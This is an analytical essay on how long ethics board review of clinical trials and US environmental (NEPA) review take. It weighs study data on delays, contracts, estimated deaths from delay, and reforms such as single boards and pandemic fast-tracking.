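
A multisite study that submits one protocol to many boards is a useful test because the study itself can't explain differences in the boards' review times. Three examples come from *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, which covers German boards; *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*; and *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, an article about a survey of US hospitals.

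| What the boards reviewed | Boards | Median days | Fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinical studies in Germany, 19 and 15 decisions | 34 | 38.5 | 0 and 130 |
| A European observational study of brain injury | 66 | 114 | 1 and 535 |
| One study at US hospitals | 68 | 30 for expedited review, 25 for full board | 1 and 303 |

No German board objected to either study, so the boards that took four months reached the same verdict as those that answered at once. The slower boards may still have asked for useful changes to the consent forms. In the American example, some boards exempted the study, most gave it an expedited review and 17% sent it to a full meeting. Expedited review took longer than full-board review, perhaps because a single reviewer has no meeting date to work to.

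A study that needs every site has to wait for the slowest board, but local teams may also be slow to apply. In a hospital improvement study that went to 14 boards, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found that site investigators took an average of 45 days to submit the application and the boards took 14 days to approve it. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a similar pattern in a US genomics network. Preparation took a median of 60 days and approval a median of 32 business days, or about 45 calendar days. The approval figure excludes one protocol that still had no approval after seven months. The quickest approval followed several years of discussions with the board's leaders, so the work began well before the submission date.

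### The board's share of opening a trial

In *Invisible Barriers to Clinical Trials*, Dilts and Sandler (2006) mapped more than 110 steps in opening a trial at the Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center in Nashville and timed the main stages. The median trial took 171 days to open. The ethics board took a median of 47 days, scientific review 70, and contracts and grants 78.5. Dilts and Sandler judged that less than a third of the board's steps improved the final protocol. Even so, halving the board's time would have saved at most about 24 days, or 14% of the total.

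How much it would really have saved depends on whether the board was on the critical path, the chain of tasks that fixes the opening date. The three medians add up to 195.5 days, more than the 171 for the whole process. Medians don't have to add up, but this suggests that some stages overlapped. Suppose a trial had exactly these three stages, each of median length. The order would make a large difference:

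| Order | Days with the board | Days without it | Delay the board adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific review, then contract and board together | 148.5 | 148.5 | 0 |
| Scientific review then board, with the contract alongside both | 117 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| Scientific review and contract together, then board | 125.5 | 78.5 | 47 |

Hospitals often have a financial reason to leave ethics review until last. As Goldfarb explained in 2006, a site that starts the review before it has a contract loses the money spent on the review if the deal falls through. Some sponsors offered to cover that cost so that the review and contract negotiations could run at the same time, but sites rarely asked them to. When the review waits for the contract, it adds its full 47 days, which the hospital could avoid without any change in the rules.

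The Vanderbilt medians don't show the order of the stages in each trial, or whether the nurses and the drug supply were ready on the day of approval. In *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* (2009), Goldfarb pointed out that a site that has just missed a board meeting has no reason to hurry its contract, so board delays may account for some of the 78.5 days spent on contracts.

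Goldfarb also disputed that contracts were usually the slower stage. He cited one month of 2007 data from Quintiles, a company that runs trials. Sites with their own ethics board took 121 days to complete contracts and 157 to complete what Quintiles called the regulatory process, which may include more than ethics review. Sites that used a central board took only 28 days to complete contracts. Ethics boards don't negotiate contracts, so the two groups of sites probably differed in other ways too.

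Scientific review was slow elsewhere as well. At the Harold C. Simmons Comprehensive Cancer Center in Dallas, it took a median of 55 days for 226 trials between 2009 and mid-2013. Trials approved at the committee's first decision took 35 days, those that needed a second decision took 68, and those that needed a third took 116. The National Cancer Institute requires this review at the cancer centres it designates, in addition to ethics board review, so these days can fairly be counted as review delay but not as delay caused by ethics boards.

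A late opening may also slow a trial after it starts. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies*, published in 2025, cites earlier research in which trials that took longer to open often enrolled patients more slowly. The delay itself may be the cause, for instance if doctors lose interest, or poor support may slow both opening and enrollment.

### What researchers report

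Before he collected the Vanderbilt data, Dilts asked people what delayed trials, and nearly everyone blamed the ethics board. He suspected this was because investigators have to act when a board sends comments, whereas contract talks go on without them. According to Goldfarb, however, when people in the industry ranked the causes of trial delay in 2005, they put contracts and budgets first, recruitment second, protocol changes third, and ethics board review fourth.

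Complaints about boards are often about more than time. Critics told Undark (2024) that boards can be overly cautious and that some consent forms do more to protect the institution from lawsuits than to inform patients. The Institute for Progress interviewed researchers and found that some had fast, helpful boards while others described severe delays unrelated to the risk of the study. In its worst case, approval took 2.5 years for a rare-disease study that used only stored samples. The university made the investigators go through a staff writer, who took six months to write a first draft, and contradictory edits followed. When the institute described the study to an independent board, the board estimated that review would take about seven days and cost $1,105.

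These interviews were informal, and the institute is campaigning for a particular reform, so they don't show how common such cases are. Most of the researchers would criticise their own board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation, which is a reason to be cautious about the high approval ratings that boards collect themselves. At Boston University, investigators answered a survey about 92 studies in the first half of 2026, and 91% agreed that the review time was acceptable for that study. The application software got the lowest rating, with 18% not finding it understandable and easy to use. The university surveys investigators only after a decision, which avoids pending-case bias but misses anyone still waiting.

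In the RAND survey, board members were also very satisfied with how well they protected participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) gathered 198 studies of ethics review, of which 63 had surveyed board members and only 28 had surveyed the researchers who apply to them.

*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011), a review of 52 studies, is the best summary of the evidence on burden. Silberman and Kahn counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. They concluded that such burdens exist and that waiting for approval had delayed some projects, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate the size of the burden or to guide reform. The exception was research at several sites, where duplicate reviews were likely to be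 burdensome. The Institute for Progress cites a review of 52 studies, evidently this one, as systematic support for researchers' complaints. The review supports the complaint about inconsistency, but not an estimate of the total burden.

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions, surveys US faculty about how much of researchers' time goes to administration, so its surveys measure workload rather than delay.

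Records do support complaints that some cases are extremely slow and that boards treat the same study differently. The slowest approvals in the multisite studies took 303 and 535 days, so a story of a year's delay is believable. Silberman and Kahn also found that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for conflicting revisions. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes 33 protocols approved in 2019 after two or more full-board reviews. Some of the delay came from the researchers' applications, but reviewers also wrote comments that were hard to understand, or raised problems in the second or third round that they had missed in the first. Researchers who complain that a board keeps changing its mind may therefore be right.

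### Does the delay cost lives?

A delay of a few months matters a great deal if patients die while they wait for a treatment. In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a way to estimate how many. Their formula, which Hunter sets out before criticising it, is

deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

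Whitney and Schneider applied their method to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attack patients. About 19,633 Americans a month would have been eligible for the treatment. The treatment cut the death rate by about 5.6 percentage points, and its use eventually rose by about 75 points. They estimated that an eight-month delay led to 6,538 deaths (the rounded figures give about 6,600).

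The eight-month figure is the most doubtful. ISIS-2 took 33.5 months to recruit 17,200 patients. The United States enrolled 12 patients a month, Britain 177 and the other countries 322. If the United States had also enrolled 177 a month, the trial would have finished recruiting in about 25.5 months, eight months sooner. If it had matched Britain's rate per head of population, the trial would have finished recruiting 20 months sooner. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, had assumed six months. Using the low end of every factor's range gives about 3,600 deaths, and using the high end gives about 20,500.

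But these months come from the difference in recruitment, which Collins attributed to consent rules, and none were spent waiting for a board's decision. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form, while British doctors could simply mention that the patient would be taking part in research. The Institute for Progress nevertheless cites the ISIS-2 deaths when discussing the harm from slow reviews. Hunter objects that informed consent is an ethical duty researchers would have even if no board enforced it, so most of this delay shouldn't count against regulation. That is a good reply to anyone who blames the boards' speed, but one can still argue that a much shorter form would have been enough.

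When the formula is applied to actual review times, only the time by which review delays the trial counts. On the ISIS-2 figures, each month of delay leads to about 817 additional deaths. A review of 47 days, Vanderbilt's median, would lead to about 1,260 if all of it delayed the trial, and none if it ran alongside a longer contract negotiation. Hunter does a similar calculation for the 77-day Australian average and gets 2,087, which assumes that all 77 days delayed the trial.

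Whitney and Schneider defended that assumption, arguing that boards now want to see the finished protocol, down to the statistics and the newspaper advertisements. Investigators must therefore complete the plan, then stop and wait for approval before they begin. This argument is convincing for a small study that has nothing else to wait for, but much less so for a commercial trial with months of contract work that could run during the review.

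An earlier Australian estimate, by Christie and colleagues in 2007, relies on even stronger assumptions. Cancer killed about 36,000 Australians a year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 lives. Ethics review of one trial had taken about two months, a sixth of a year, so they attributed 60 deaths a year to the delay. The estimate assumes that every improvement in Australian survival came from research that an Australian board had held up for two months.

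Hunter also argues that most trials don't find a life-saving treatment, and that delaying those causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider accepted this and would have counted only the successful trials. His more original objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. That may be true where researchers' time is the scarce resource, since a delay to one project brings another forward. The objection is weaker for a trial like ISIS-2, which was limited by patient recruitment, or for a project more valuable than the work that filled the gap.

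The dispute continues in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026), where the engineer Joshua Pearce answers Min-Fu Tsan, who had said there was no data showing that ethics boards delay trials. Pearce is right that reviews take time and that some could be much faster, and he cites a scheme that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. But two of his other figures measure more than the delay an ethics board added. The 784 days he quotes from a stroke trial run from the first submission to any regulator until a site was ready to start, and another figure, 216 days, begins at a kickoff call before the board had the application.

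Whitney makes a far larger claim in a later book. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Even if the first number is right, it leaves out the injuries and deception that boards also exist to prevent. Whitney and Schneider said in 2011 that a complete analysis should include the lives that regulation saves.

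The benefits of review are as hard to measure as the delay. The ethicist Alex John London told Undark that researchers would probably write worse protocols and consent forms if they didn't know a committee would read them. If so, part of the benefit comes before submission and isn't recorded in the board's files. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (January 2023) still called for action to examine whether boards are effective. None of the 198 studies that Nicholls and colleagues collected was a controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise.

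## What happened when research ethics review was reorganised

If slow ethics review holds research back, studies should start sooner once review gets faster. Several reforms let us check this, and most of them shortened the wait for approval. The evidence that patients joined studies sooner is weaker. The clearest gain, in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic, came mainly from faster contracts.

### One board for many sites

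Before the reorganisation, a study at 40 American hospitals might need approval from 40 boards, all reading the same protocol. When the US health department began rewriting the Common Rule in 2011, its aims included reducing delay for investigators, according to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required a single board for its multisite studies since 2018. Since 2020, the Common Rule has required the same for multisite studies that any federal agency conducts or funds. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* gives exceptions for studies where a law requires more than one review and for those where the federal agency decides that a single board is not appropriate.

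Industry trials without federal money fall outside both requirements. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to include them. In July 2026 Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a law firm's summary of the health department's latest plans, still listed the change as a "potential rulemaking". Such a rule can take more than a year to make, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

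The best-known evidence for a single board comes from *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021), a Duke University study of nine large heart trials that enrolled patients between 2004 and 2017. The researchers counted the days at each North American site from the arrival of the final protocol to approval and to the first patient's enrolment. Approval meant the ethics decision plus the paperwork the sponsor needed before it could ship the drug. A central board, which decides for many sites, reviewed the trial at 798 sites, and a local board reviewed it at 1,209. Another 218 sites had no record of the type of board.

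| Trials that began enrolling in | Type of board | Sites with approval | Median days to approval | Median days to first patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | Central | 258 | 92 | 203 |
| 2004–2007 | Local | 863 | 161 | 278 |
| 2008–2012 | Central | 540 | 71 | 196 |
| 2008–2012 | Local | 346 | 181 | 305 |
| All years | Central | 798 | 78 | 199 |
| All years | Local | 1,209 | 165 | 287 |

Over all years, sites with a central board got approval 87 days sooner and enrolled their first patient 88 days sooner. These gaps are weak evidence that faster approval brought enrolment forward by the same amount, because sites were not randomly assigned to a type of board and other figures in the same study make such a large effect doubtful.

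Contracts took a median of 143 days. About half the sites (49.6%) finished the contract first, then waited a median of 30 more days for approval. The rest got approval first, then waited a median of 46 more days for the contract. If sites worked on both at once, instant approval would have opened the first group about a month earlier, well short of 88 days, and would not have opened the second group any earlier.

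A faster board would save more time at sites that did ethics review and contracting one after the other, which Goyal and colleagues say many institutions do. The published comparison covers only approval and first enrolment. Contract times for each type of board would help show how much of the gap the boards caused. The central-board sites may also have been quicker at everything. A private clinic with no board of its own might have fewer lawyers to consult. The study could not compare academic with non-academic sites.

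The change over time is somewhat better evidence for central boards. Their share of sites rose from about 20% to 59% between the two periods. If each switch saved 88 days, the median time to first patient should have fallen by about 34 days (39% of 88), and it fell by 30, from 267 to 237. The close match may be a coincidence. Median contract time also fell by 48 days, which an ethics board can't directly cause, and the later trials mostly recruited outpatients. Sites that kept local boards got slower, perhaps because the quickest ones had switched.

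*Factors Influencing Timely Initiation of Clinical Trials* (2024), a preprint, reports a comparison adjusted for the use of a contract research company and the project manager's experience. With a local board, approval took about twice as long (a ratio of 2.06), while contracts took about the same time (1.02). The first patient joined 22% later, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The preprint's abstract describes only 20 trials, so a real delay of a month or two could easily have gone undetected.

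The hospital improvement study with 14 local boards suggests that reorganising review could save some studies only a little time. Patel and colleagues found that sites spent 45 days preparing, 14 days in review and, after approval, another 30 days before starting, so removing the boards' time altogether would have saved 14 of the 89 days. A single board might also have shortened the preparation, and some of the last 30 days may have been scheduled, since the sites started in planned waves.

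The trade press tends to skip this step. HIT Consultant blames separate hospital reviews for pushing the time needed to open a trial well past 160 days. That total is believable, since sites in the Duke study took a median of 171 days to become ready to enrol. But contracts alone took a median of 143 days, so replacing local boards would not shorten the total by much at sites that already handle contracts and ethics review at the same time.

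### Agreements between institutions

A hospital that uses an outside board must first sign a reliance agreement, accepting that board's decision in place of its own, and these agreements also take time. The ADAPTABLE trial, which compared two doses of aspirin in 15,000 heart patients, tried to use one board for the whole country and failed. Marquis-Gravel, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials*, explain that some institutions feared liability if an outside board missed a problem, although federal policy would not hold them responsible for that board's failures.

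Most sites ended up relying on one board within their regional network, in some cases followed by an administrative check at each hospital. The median time from sending out the documents to approval was 199 days, with a range of 31 to 474. In three networks, a single board approved the study for several sites, and these approvals took 111, 125 and 230 days. Three cases are too few to show much about whether a single board is faster. The trial also used online consent, which was unfamiliar to many boards, so a more conventional study might have been approved faster.

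The Duke and ADAPTABLE sites that used a central or shared board had mostly agreed to do so before a mandate required it. A mandate brings in reluctant hospitals, which may keep their own checks alongside the outside board and so could save less time than the volunteers did. But a mandate might also make agreements routine, so that hospitals no longer argue about whether to sign one.

A fair evaluation would compare first-patient dates in NIH-funded studies before and after 2018, using industry trials at the same hospitals as the comparison group because the rule for those trials has not changed. RAPS's *Stakeholders seek flexibility* reports that the Association of American Medical Colleges suggested a pilot program and asked for a two-year lead-in before the FDA's requirement takes effect. That seems sensible because it would cost little compared with reorganising review for every industry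 trial in the country and then finding that contracts were causing the delay.

HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* relies on international comparison. Trials in Australia can begin fewer than 70 days after the final protocol is submitted, with regulatory approval in 21 to 28 days. The comparison shows that a much faster start is possible, but not how much time a single board would save, because Australia differs from the United States in far more than the number of boards.

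### Settling changes at the meeting

The Medical College of Wisconsin in Milwaukee has a "Real-Time IRB" scheme in which the lead investigator and a study coordinator attend the board meeting. If the board wants a change, the researchers make it on a computer while the meeting continues, and the board can then approve the study before the meeting ends. The sponsor's staff stay by the phone, because researchers often need the sponsor's permission to reword a consent form.

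Ryan Spellecy, who directs the college's research protection program, described a typical case in Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*. The application lists 30 participants, but the consent form lists 40 because somebody attached an old version. Fixing this used to take a week or two. With the real-time process, turnaround fell from 70.6 days to 20, and it averaged 18 days in 2019.

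These figures compare a select group of studies with studies in general. According to the original announcement, Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, investigators nominated themselves and qualified only if boards had approved at least three of their protocols at the first meeting within the previous two years. Such teams would probably have beaten the 70.6-day average anyway. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026) also requires the study to be a departmental priority, which presumably means that someone senior is following up on the paperwork.

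The measured period may also have changed. Teams must now finish all side reviews before the meeting, which the college aims to hold within 14 to 20 days of receiving the application. In the University of California's records, trials with side reviews had the longest approval times. If Wisconsin teams complete these reviews before they submit, part of the 50 days saved has only moved to the uncounted time before submission. The college could have avoided most of these problems by drawing lots among the eligible studies.

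Spellecy gave no dates for contracts or first patients. If a team's contract took 143 days, as at the median Duke site, shortening a concurrent review from 71 days to 20 would not let the study open any earlier. A team with everything else ready would gain about 50 days, and a department's priority studies may well be in that position.

The scheme also needs an extra employee to usher the team around, so although it adds only three to ten minutes to a meeting, each meeting takes just one such study. A committee that met every two weeks could handle 26 a year. Spellecy acknowledged this limit, saying the process was no "magic bullet".

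### Emergency review during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave governments a strong reason to hurry, and data from the REMAP-CAP trial show what happened in 19 countries. The trial tests treatments for severe pneumonia and adds new ones by submitting an extra section of the protocol in each country. Van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues (2025), in *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials*, collected the dates for 257 hospital contracts and 232 approvals in the trial's European region. All the countries reviewed identical documents. The approval time runs until both the medicines regulator and the ethics committee have agreed, so it measures more than ethics review.

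| Median days | UK, 2016 to March 2020 | UK, pandemic | Other countries, 2016 to March 2020 | Other countries, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To sign a hospital's contract | 196 | 5 | 224 | 183 |
| To approve a protocol section | 19 | 8 | 109 | 115 |
| From approval to first patient | Too few cases | 26 | Too few cases | 116 |

In Britain, approval got 11 days faster and contract signing got 191 days faster. Before the pandemic, a British hospital typically took ten times as long to sign its contract as reviewers took to approve a protocol section. If both began together, speeding up review alone would have saved no time, because the study would still have had to wait for the contract. Standard contracts already existed, but hospitals negotiated over them anyway. For priority COVID-19 studies, the government adopted a firm policy against changing the contract.

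In the other countries, contract times fell by 18%, though that estimate is statistically uncertain. Approval got no faster, although many governments had set up expedited procedures. Median approval time rose from 21 days to 146 in Germany, from 57 to 123 in Spain and from 33 to 63 in the Netherlands, though each figure comes from 15 approvals or fewer. Van Hout and colleagues suspect that reviewers were short-staffed. That fits the queueing arithmetic, since expedited procedures help little when there are too few people to run them.

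France did better. It passed a law for priority trials, and some volunteer committees assessed COVID-19 applications every day. Approval took a median of 27 days, and the first patient joined a median of 30 days later.

Labelling rules also caused delays after approval. The Netherlands required full trial labels on ordinary drugs such as aspirin and simvastatin, even though hospital staff were giving them to inpatients. Central pharmacies had to relabel and distribute the drugs, which slowed enrolment. The UK, France, Spain and Portugal waived the requirement.

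Britain took 90 days less than the other countries to get from approval to first patient, but better administration probably explains only part of that difference. Britain signed up 132 hospitals during the pandemic, and the other countries together signed up 78. A country with more hospitals looking for patients will usually find its first one sooner. Infections also came in waves, and a treatment approved between waves might have had nobody to treat.

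In October 2020 the US health department exempted some COVID-19 research that it conducted or supported from its new single-board rule, according to its *Single IRB Exception Determinations*. Officials evidently did not think a single board would always be fastest in an emergency.

### Central review in Britain and the European Union

Britain's earlier experience shows that local approvals can delay trials even when ethics review is quick. *Opening research sites in multicentre clinical trials within the UK* describes a system in which an ethics committee approved a trial and then each National Health Service trust involved, the body that runs local hospitals, gave its own approval. When a trial added a hospital, the ethics letter usually came within days. In September 2013 a parliamentary report called the separate local approvals the biggest barrier to starting trials, and one cause of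 a 22% fall in the number of trials between 2007 and 2011. American hospitals that hand ethics review to an outside board still keep their contract offices and other committees, so they could easily face similar delays.

The European Union has tried to centralise the whole application through its Clinical Trials Regulation, which since January 2022 has let sponsors file once for several countries and has set fixed deadlines for reviewers. REMAP-CAP moved to the new system only in February 2024, after van Hout and colleagues' study period, so their figures come from the old system, which the regulation was meant to improve. One protocol for corticosteroids took 6 days to approve in France and 642 days in Italy, where the authorities rejected it and later accepted it unchanged.

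Deadlines ought to narrow that range. They would do less for starting dates, because outside Britain during the pandemic, contracts took a median of 183 days and approvals 115. Faster approval would not help a new hospital that was still negotiating its contract. Countries also keep control over national requirements such as drug labels, and adding a hospital to a trial still counts as a substantial change that needs approval, whereas the UK now treats it as a minor one.

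### What faster review did to quality

Supporters of a single board expect it to work faster and protect patients better. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites Jerry Menikoff's 2010 argument that when many boards review the same study, responsibility is spread so thinly that participants may face undue risks. Each board can assume that another has checked the difficult part.

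Defenders of local review usually argue that local members know things an outside board doesn't. In one Wisconsin meeting, a pharmacist on the board pointed out that the researchers planned to disguise the study drug with covers for intravenous bags, but the drug came in a bottle. The team agreed on a solution at the meeting. The mistake might otherwise have surfaced after the study opened, so the review may have saved time. But an outside board with a good pharmacist could have caught it too.

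Deepak Bhatt, a Harvard cardiologist, favours central boards. In *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start-Up Times* (2021), he doubted that local boards add much protection in multicentre trials, which several other bodies have usually reviewed already, and said he had seen no downside to central boards. He has long experience of such trials, but this is an impression, and researchers have an interest in quick approval.

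Van Hout and colleagues come closest to a measurement. Committees made few or no changes to the REMAP-CAP protocols, even when review took months, so faster review did not seem to make the assessments worse. This is reasonable evidence that the extra months achieved little in this trial, but weaker evidence about other trials, because some of the submissions were additions to a trial that reviewers in the same country had already approved. The researchers also left a closer study of the assessments to others.

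Neither Goyal and colleagues nor van Hout and colleagues compared injuries, complaints or participants' understanding of the consent form under fast and slow review, and Spellecy reported no such comparison for Wisconsin. Serious injuries are too rare for a single hospital to detect a difference. Understanding would be much easier to test. Participants in ADAPTABLE answered six questions about the study before they signed, and researchers running a trial with both central and local boards could ask the same questions at every site and compare the answers.

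## How long environmental review takes and whether it holds projects up

US federal agencies finish most environmental reviews within a few months, but a full environmental impact statement (EIS) usually takes two to three years, and a few have taken more than fifteen. Researchers mostly attribute the long reviews to thin staffing, unstable funding and changes to the projects themselves. The case that review delays projects is stronger for large energy and transport projects, because opponents often sue over them and agencies write longer documents in case they do.

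### Three tiers

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has a third tier of review, the categorical exclusion, below the assessment and the impact statement described earlier. It covers kinds of action that an agency has found to be normally harmless, such as routine maintenance. The agency only has to confirm that nothing about the case is unusual. An assessment is for actions whose effects are minor or uncertain. In an impact statement, the agency must compare several alternatives, including doing nothing, and respond to public comments.

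Nobody keeps a complete count of all three tiers. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) combined government estimates to get a total of about 51,000 reviews a year, of which about 95% were exclusions, 5% were assessments and fewer than 1% were impact statements. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) gives a higher total of over 100,000 federal actions a year. In energy, Zapatka and Landau's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, found that 91% of about 32,000 reviews were exclusions.

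Long reviews are rare, and defenders of NEPA often cite the 1% figure to show this, but the figure counts a research grant and a power station as one review each. Zapatka and Landau point out that many exclusions cover administrative tasks and research funding, and that larger solar projects are more likely to get a fuller review. Complaints about delays to power lines and pipelines concern the projects most likely to need an EIS, so the 1% figure doesn't refute them.

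### Why the published averages differ

An agency begins an EIS by publishing a notice of intent. It writes a draft, invites comments, and publishes a final statement. Weeks or months later, it signs a record of decision, which states what it has chosen to do.

The most quoted average, 4.5 years, comes from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020). It is the mean time from the notice of intent to the record of decision for 1,276 statements. On average, the draft took two years and eight months, the final statement another year and five months, and the decision another five months. A quarter of the statements took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than 6. One took 21 years and another took 25, which pulls up the mean.

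The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) extended the count to 1,903 statements and reported much shorter times, with a median of 2.2 years for 2024. But it used medians and measured only to the final statement, because the two-year deadline Congress set in 2023 ends there. The table gives the figures in years, including a competing count for 2024 from the National Association of Environmental Professionals' *2024 Annual NEPA Report* (2025).

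| Final statements published in | Clock stops at | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2018 | Final statement | Not given | 3.2 |
| 2021–2024 | Record of decision | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 2021–2024 | Final statement | Not given | 2.4 |
| 2024 | Final statement | Not given | 2.2 |
| 2024, rival count | Final statement | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The old figure of 4.5 years and the newer figure of 2.4 differ by 2.1 years, but only 0.8 of that is a real difference between the two periods. Switching from the mean to the median accounts for 1.0 year, and switching the endpoint from the record of decision to the final statement accounts for 0.3. Measured the old way, as a mean to the record of decision, reviews got 0.7 years shorter.

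The final statement is the better end point for judging how long the analysis takes, but the record of decision matters more to a developer, who usually can't start building without it. The median gap between the two was 2.8 months, although the rules required a wait of only 30 days.

The recorded start of a review is less reliable than the recorded end, because some agencies do a lot of work before they publish the notice of intent, and some make the applicant collect environmental data first. In 2010–2018, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission averaged 2.7 years to a decision and the Federal Highway Administration averaged 7.4 years, but without dates for the earlier work nobody can tell how much of that difference is real. The 2023 deadline also gives every agency a reason to do more work before the official start.

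The two counts for 2024 differ partly because the professional association included supplemental statements, which update an earlier EIS, and the council left them out. The association also gives two different figures, 52.5% and 33%, for the share of 2024 statements that agencies finished within two years. Its table adds up to 33% within two years and 52.5% within three, so the larger figure is almost certainly the three-year share. The council's two-year share for 2024 is 41%.

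The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison year. The 2024 median was 39% lower than in 2019 but only 20% lower than in 2010. The council groups statements by the year they finished, so a very slow review isn't counted until it ends. The council recommends survival analysis, the method for open cases described earlier. Agencies are also writing far fewer statements. By the association's count, final statements fell from 306 in 2004 to 78 in 2023, then rose to 123 in 2024. With fewer cases, each one might get more attention, so review times could have fallen even without reform.

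The newest figures cover energy only. Zapatka and Landau found that an environmental impact statement (EIS) for low-carbon energy and related projects, such as power lines, took a median of 2.75 years from start to decision. The median for solar projects was 1.75 years. Environmental assessments took a median of 10 months for the whole group and 12 months for solar. The records span roughly 2010 to 2025 and many lack a start or end date, so these medians don't show whether reviews got faster after 2024.

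### What makes a review slow

The US Forest Service, which reviews logging, ski areas and communication towers, has the best records for finding causes, and has tracked all three tiers since the mid-2000s. Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020), in *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, analysed 33,976 decisions from 2005 to 2018. The median time was 105 days for an exclusion, 392 for an assessment and 882 for an EIS. Only 1.9% of decisions needed an EIS.

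Review times varied widely among offices working under the same law. The median impact statement took less than two years in one region and more than four in another. Black Hills National Forest wrote 24 impact statements, more than any other forest, and averaged 1.6 years each. As with the University of California's ethics boards, the rules alone don't determine how long a review takes.

Fleischman and colleagues concluded that NEPA does not generally delay Forest Service projects and that the main obstacle is a lack of money and staff. Their best evidence is a steep fall in activity. The agency started 2,716 exclusions in 2005 and 1,218 in 2018, and new assessments fell from 614 in 2009 to 153 in 2018. NEPA's rules hardly changed in those years, but firefighting took 51% of the agency's funding in 2014, up from 17% in 1995. In 2011 the agency had one employee qualified to inspect and manage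 967 leases for communication towers, so an applicant who wanted to put up an antenna that year could have waited a long time for reasons unrelated to environmental analysis.

Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021), in *Response to the Journal of Forestry Article*, disputed this. They agreed that the number of reviews had fallen, but found that the budgets that pay for them were flat or rising. If they are right, each review may have required more work over time, which would also reduce the number an office could start. Neither side's data settle the dispute. The Forest Service records also don't indicate whether a crew and its equipment were ready when the decision came, so they can't show how much the reviews delayed work on the ground.

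In 2022, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, looked at 41,194 decisions from the same database. The tiers overlapped a great deal:

| Days to decision | Fastest 10% took at most | Median | Slowest 10% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 30 | 112 | 481 |
| Environmental assessment | 133 | 445 | 1,306 |
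| Impact statement | 395 | 1,007 | 2,415 |

About 11% of exclusions took longer than the median assessment, although an exclusion requires very little analysis. Ruple and colleagues built a statistical model to predict each review's length from its tier, starting year, region and type of activity, but it explained only 25% of the variation. They concluded that many delays come from outside NEPA and that moving projects to a lighter tier may not speed them up.

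The first conclusion goes further than the model can support. The other 75% of the variation reflects everything the model left out, including staff shortages and late paperwork from applicants, as well as public controversy and fear of lawsuits, which are part of how NEPA works. A factor can also have a large effect in a model that explains little of the variation. For a project that started in 2016, the model predicted that an assessment would take more than four times as long as an exclusion for the same activity in the same region. Some of that gap must reflect harder projects going into the higher tier, so a lighter tier would not save all of that time, though it would probably save some.

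The case studies in the same article are better evidence for outside causes. Land exchanges, in which the agency swaps parcels with private owners, took 75.5% longer than the model would otherwise predict. Government auditors blamed a lack of qualified staff, inadequate funding and the low priority managers gave to exchanges. Nearly all reviews of oil projects were quick, but a few exclusions stayed open for more than 1,000 days, possibly because the operator had other priorities or the market had changed. Such cases raise the average review time even if the applicant was in no hurry.

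The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”*, which summarises a review of more than 40 documents, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites a survey in which agencies named factors outside NEPA as the cause of delay 68% to 84% of the time. This is reported evidence, and it comes from the people who run the reviews. The paper also cites a finding that assessments and impact statements take up about a fifth of a Forest Service project's total planned time. If work can't begin until the review ends, the review delays the project by that full fifth of the planned time.

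The closest available comparison of government decisions with and without NEPA review comes from endangered species law. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether NEPA applies when the government designates habitat for a species, so some designations went through NEPA review and others did not. Ruple and colleagues note that those with a review finished 93 days sooner on average. This is evidence that NEPA does not always add time. The reviews may have made officials organise their work earlier. But the two groups came from different parts of the country, and designating habitat is very different from building a pipeline.

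### Lawsuits and the paperwork they cause

Ruple and Race estimated that opponents challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013. The rate rises with the tier of review. In the Forest Service records, lawsuits followed fewer than 1% of exclusions, 2% of assessments and 12% of impact statements.

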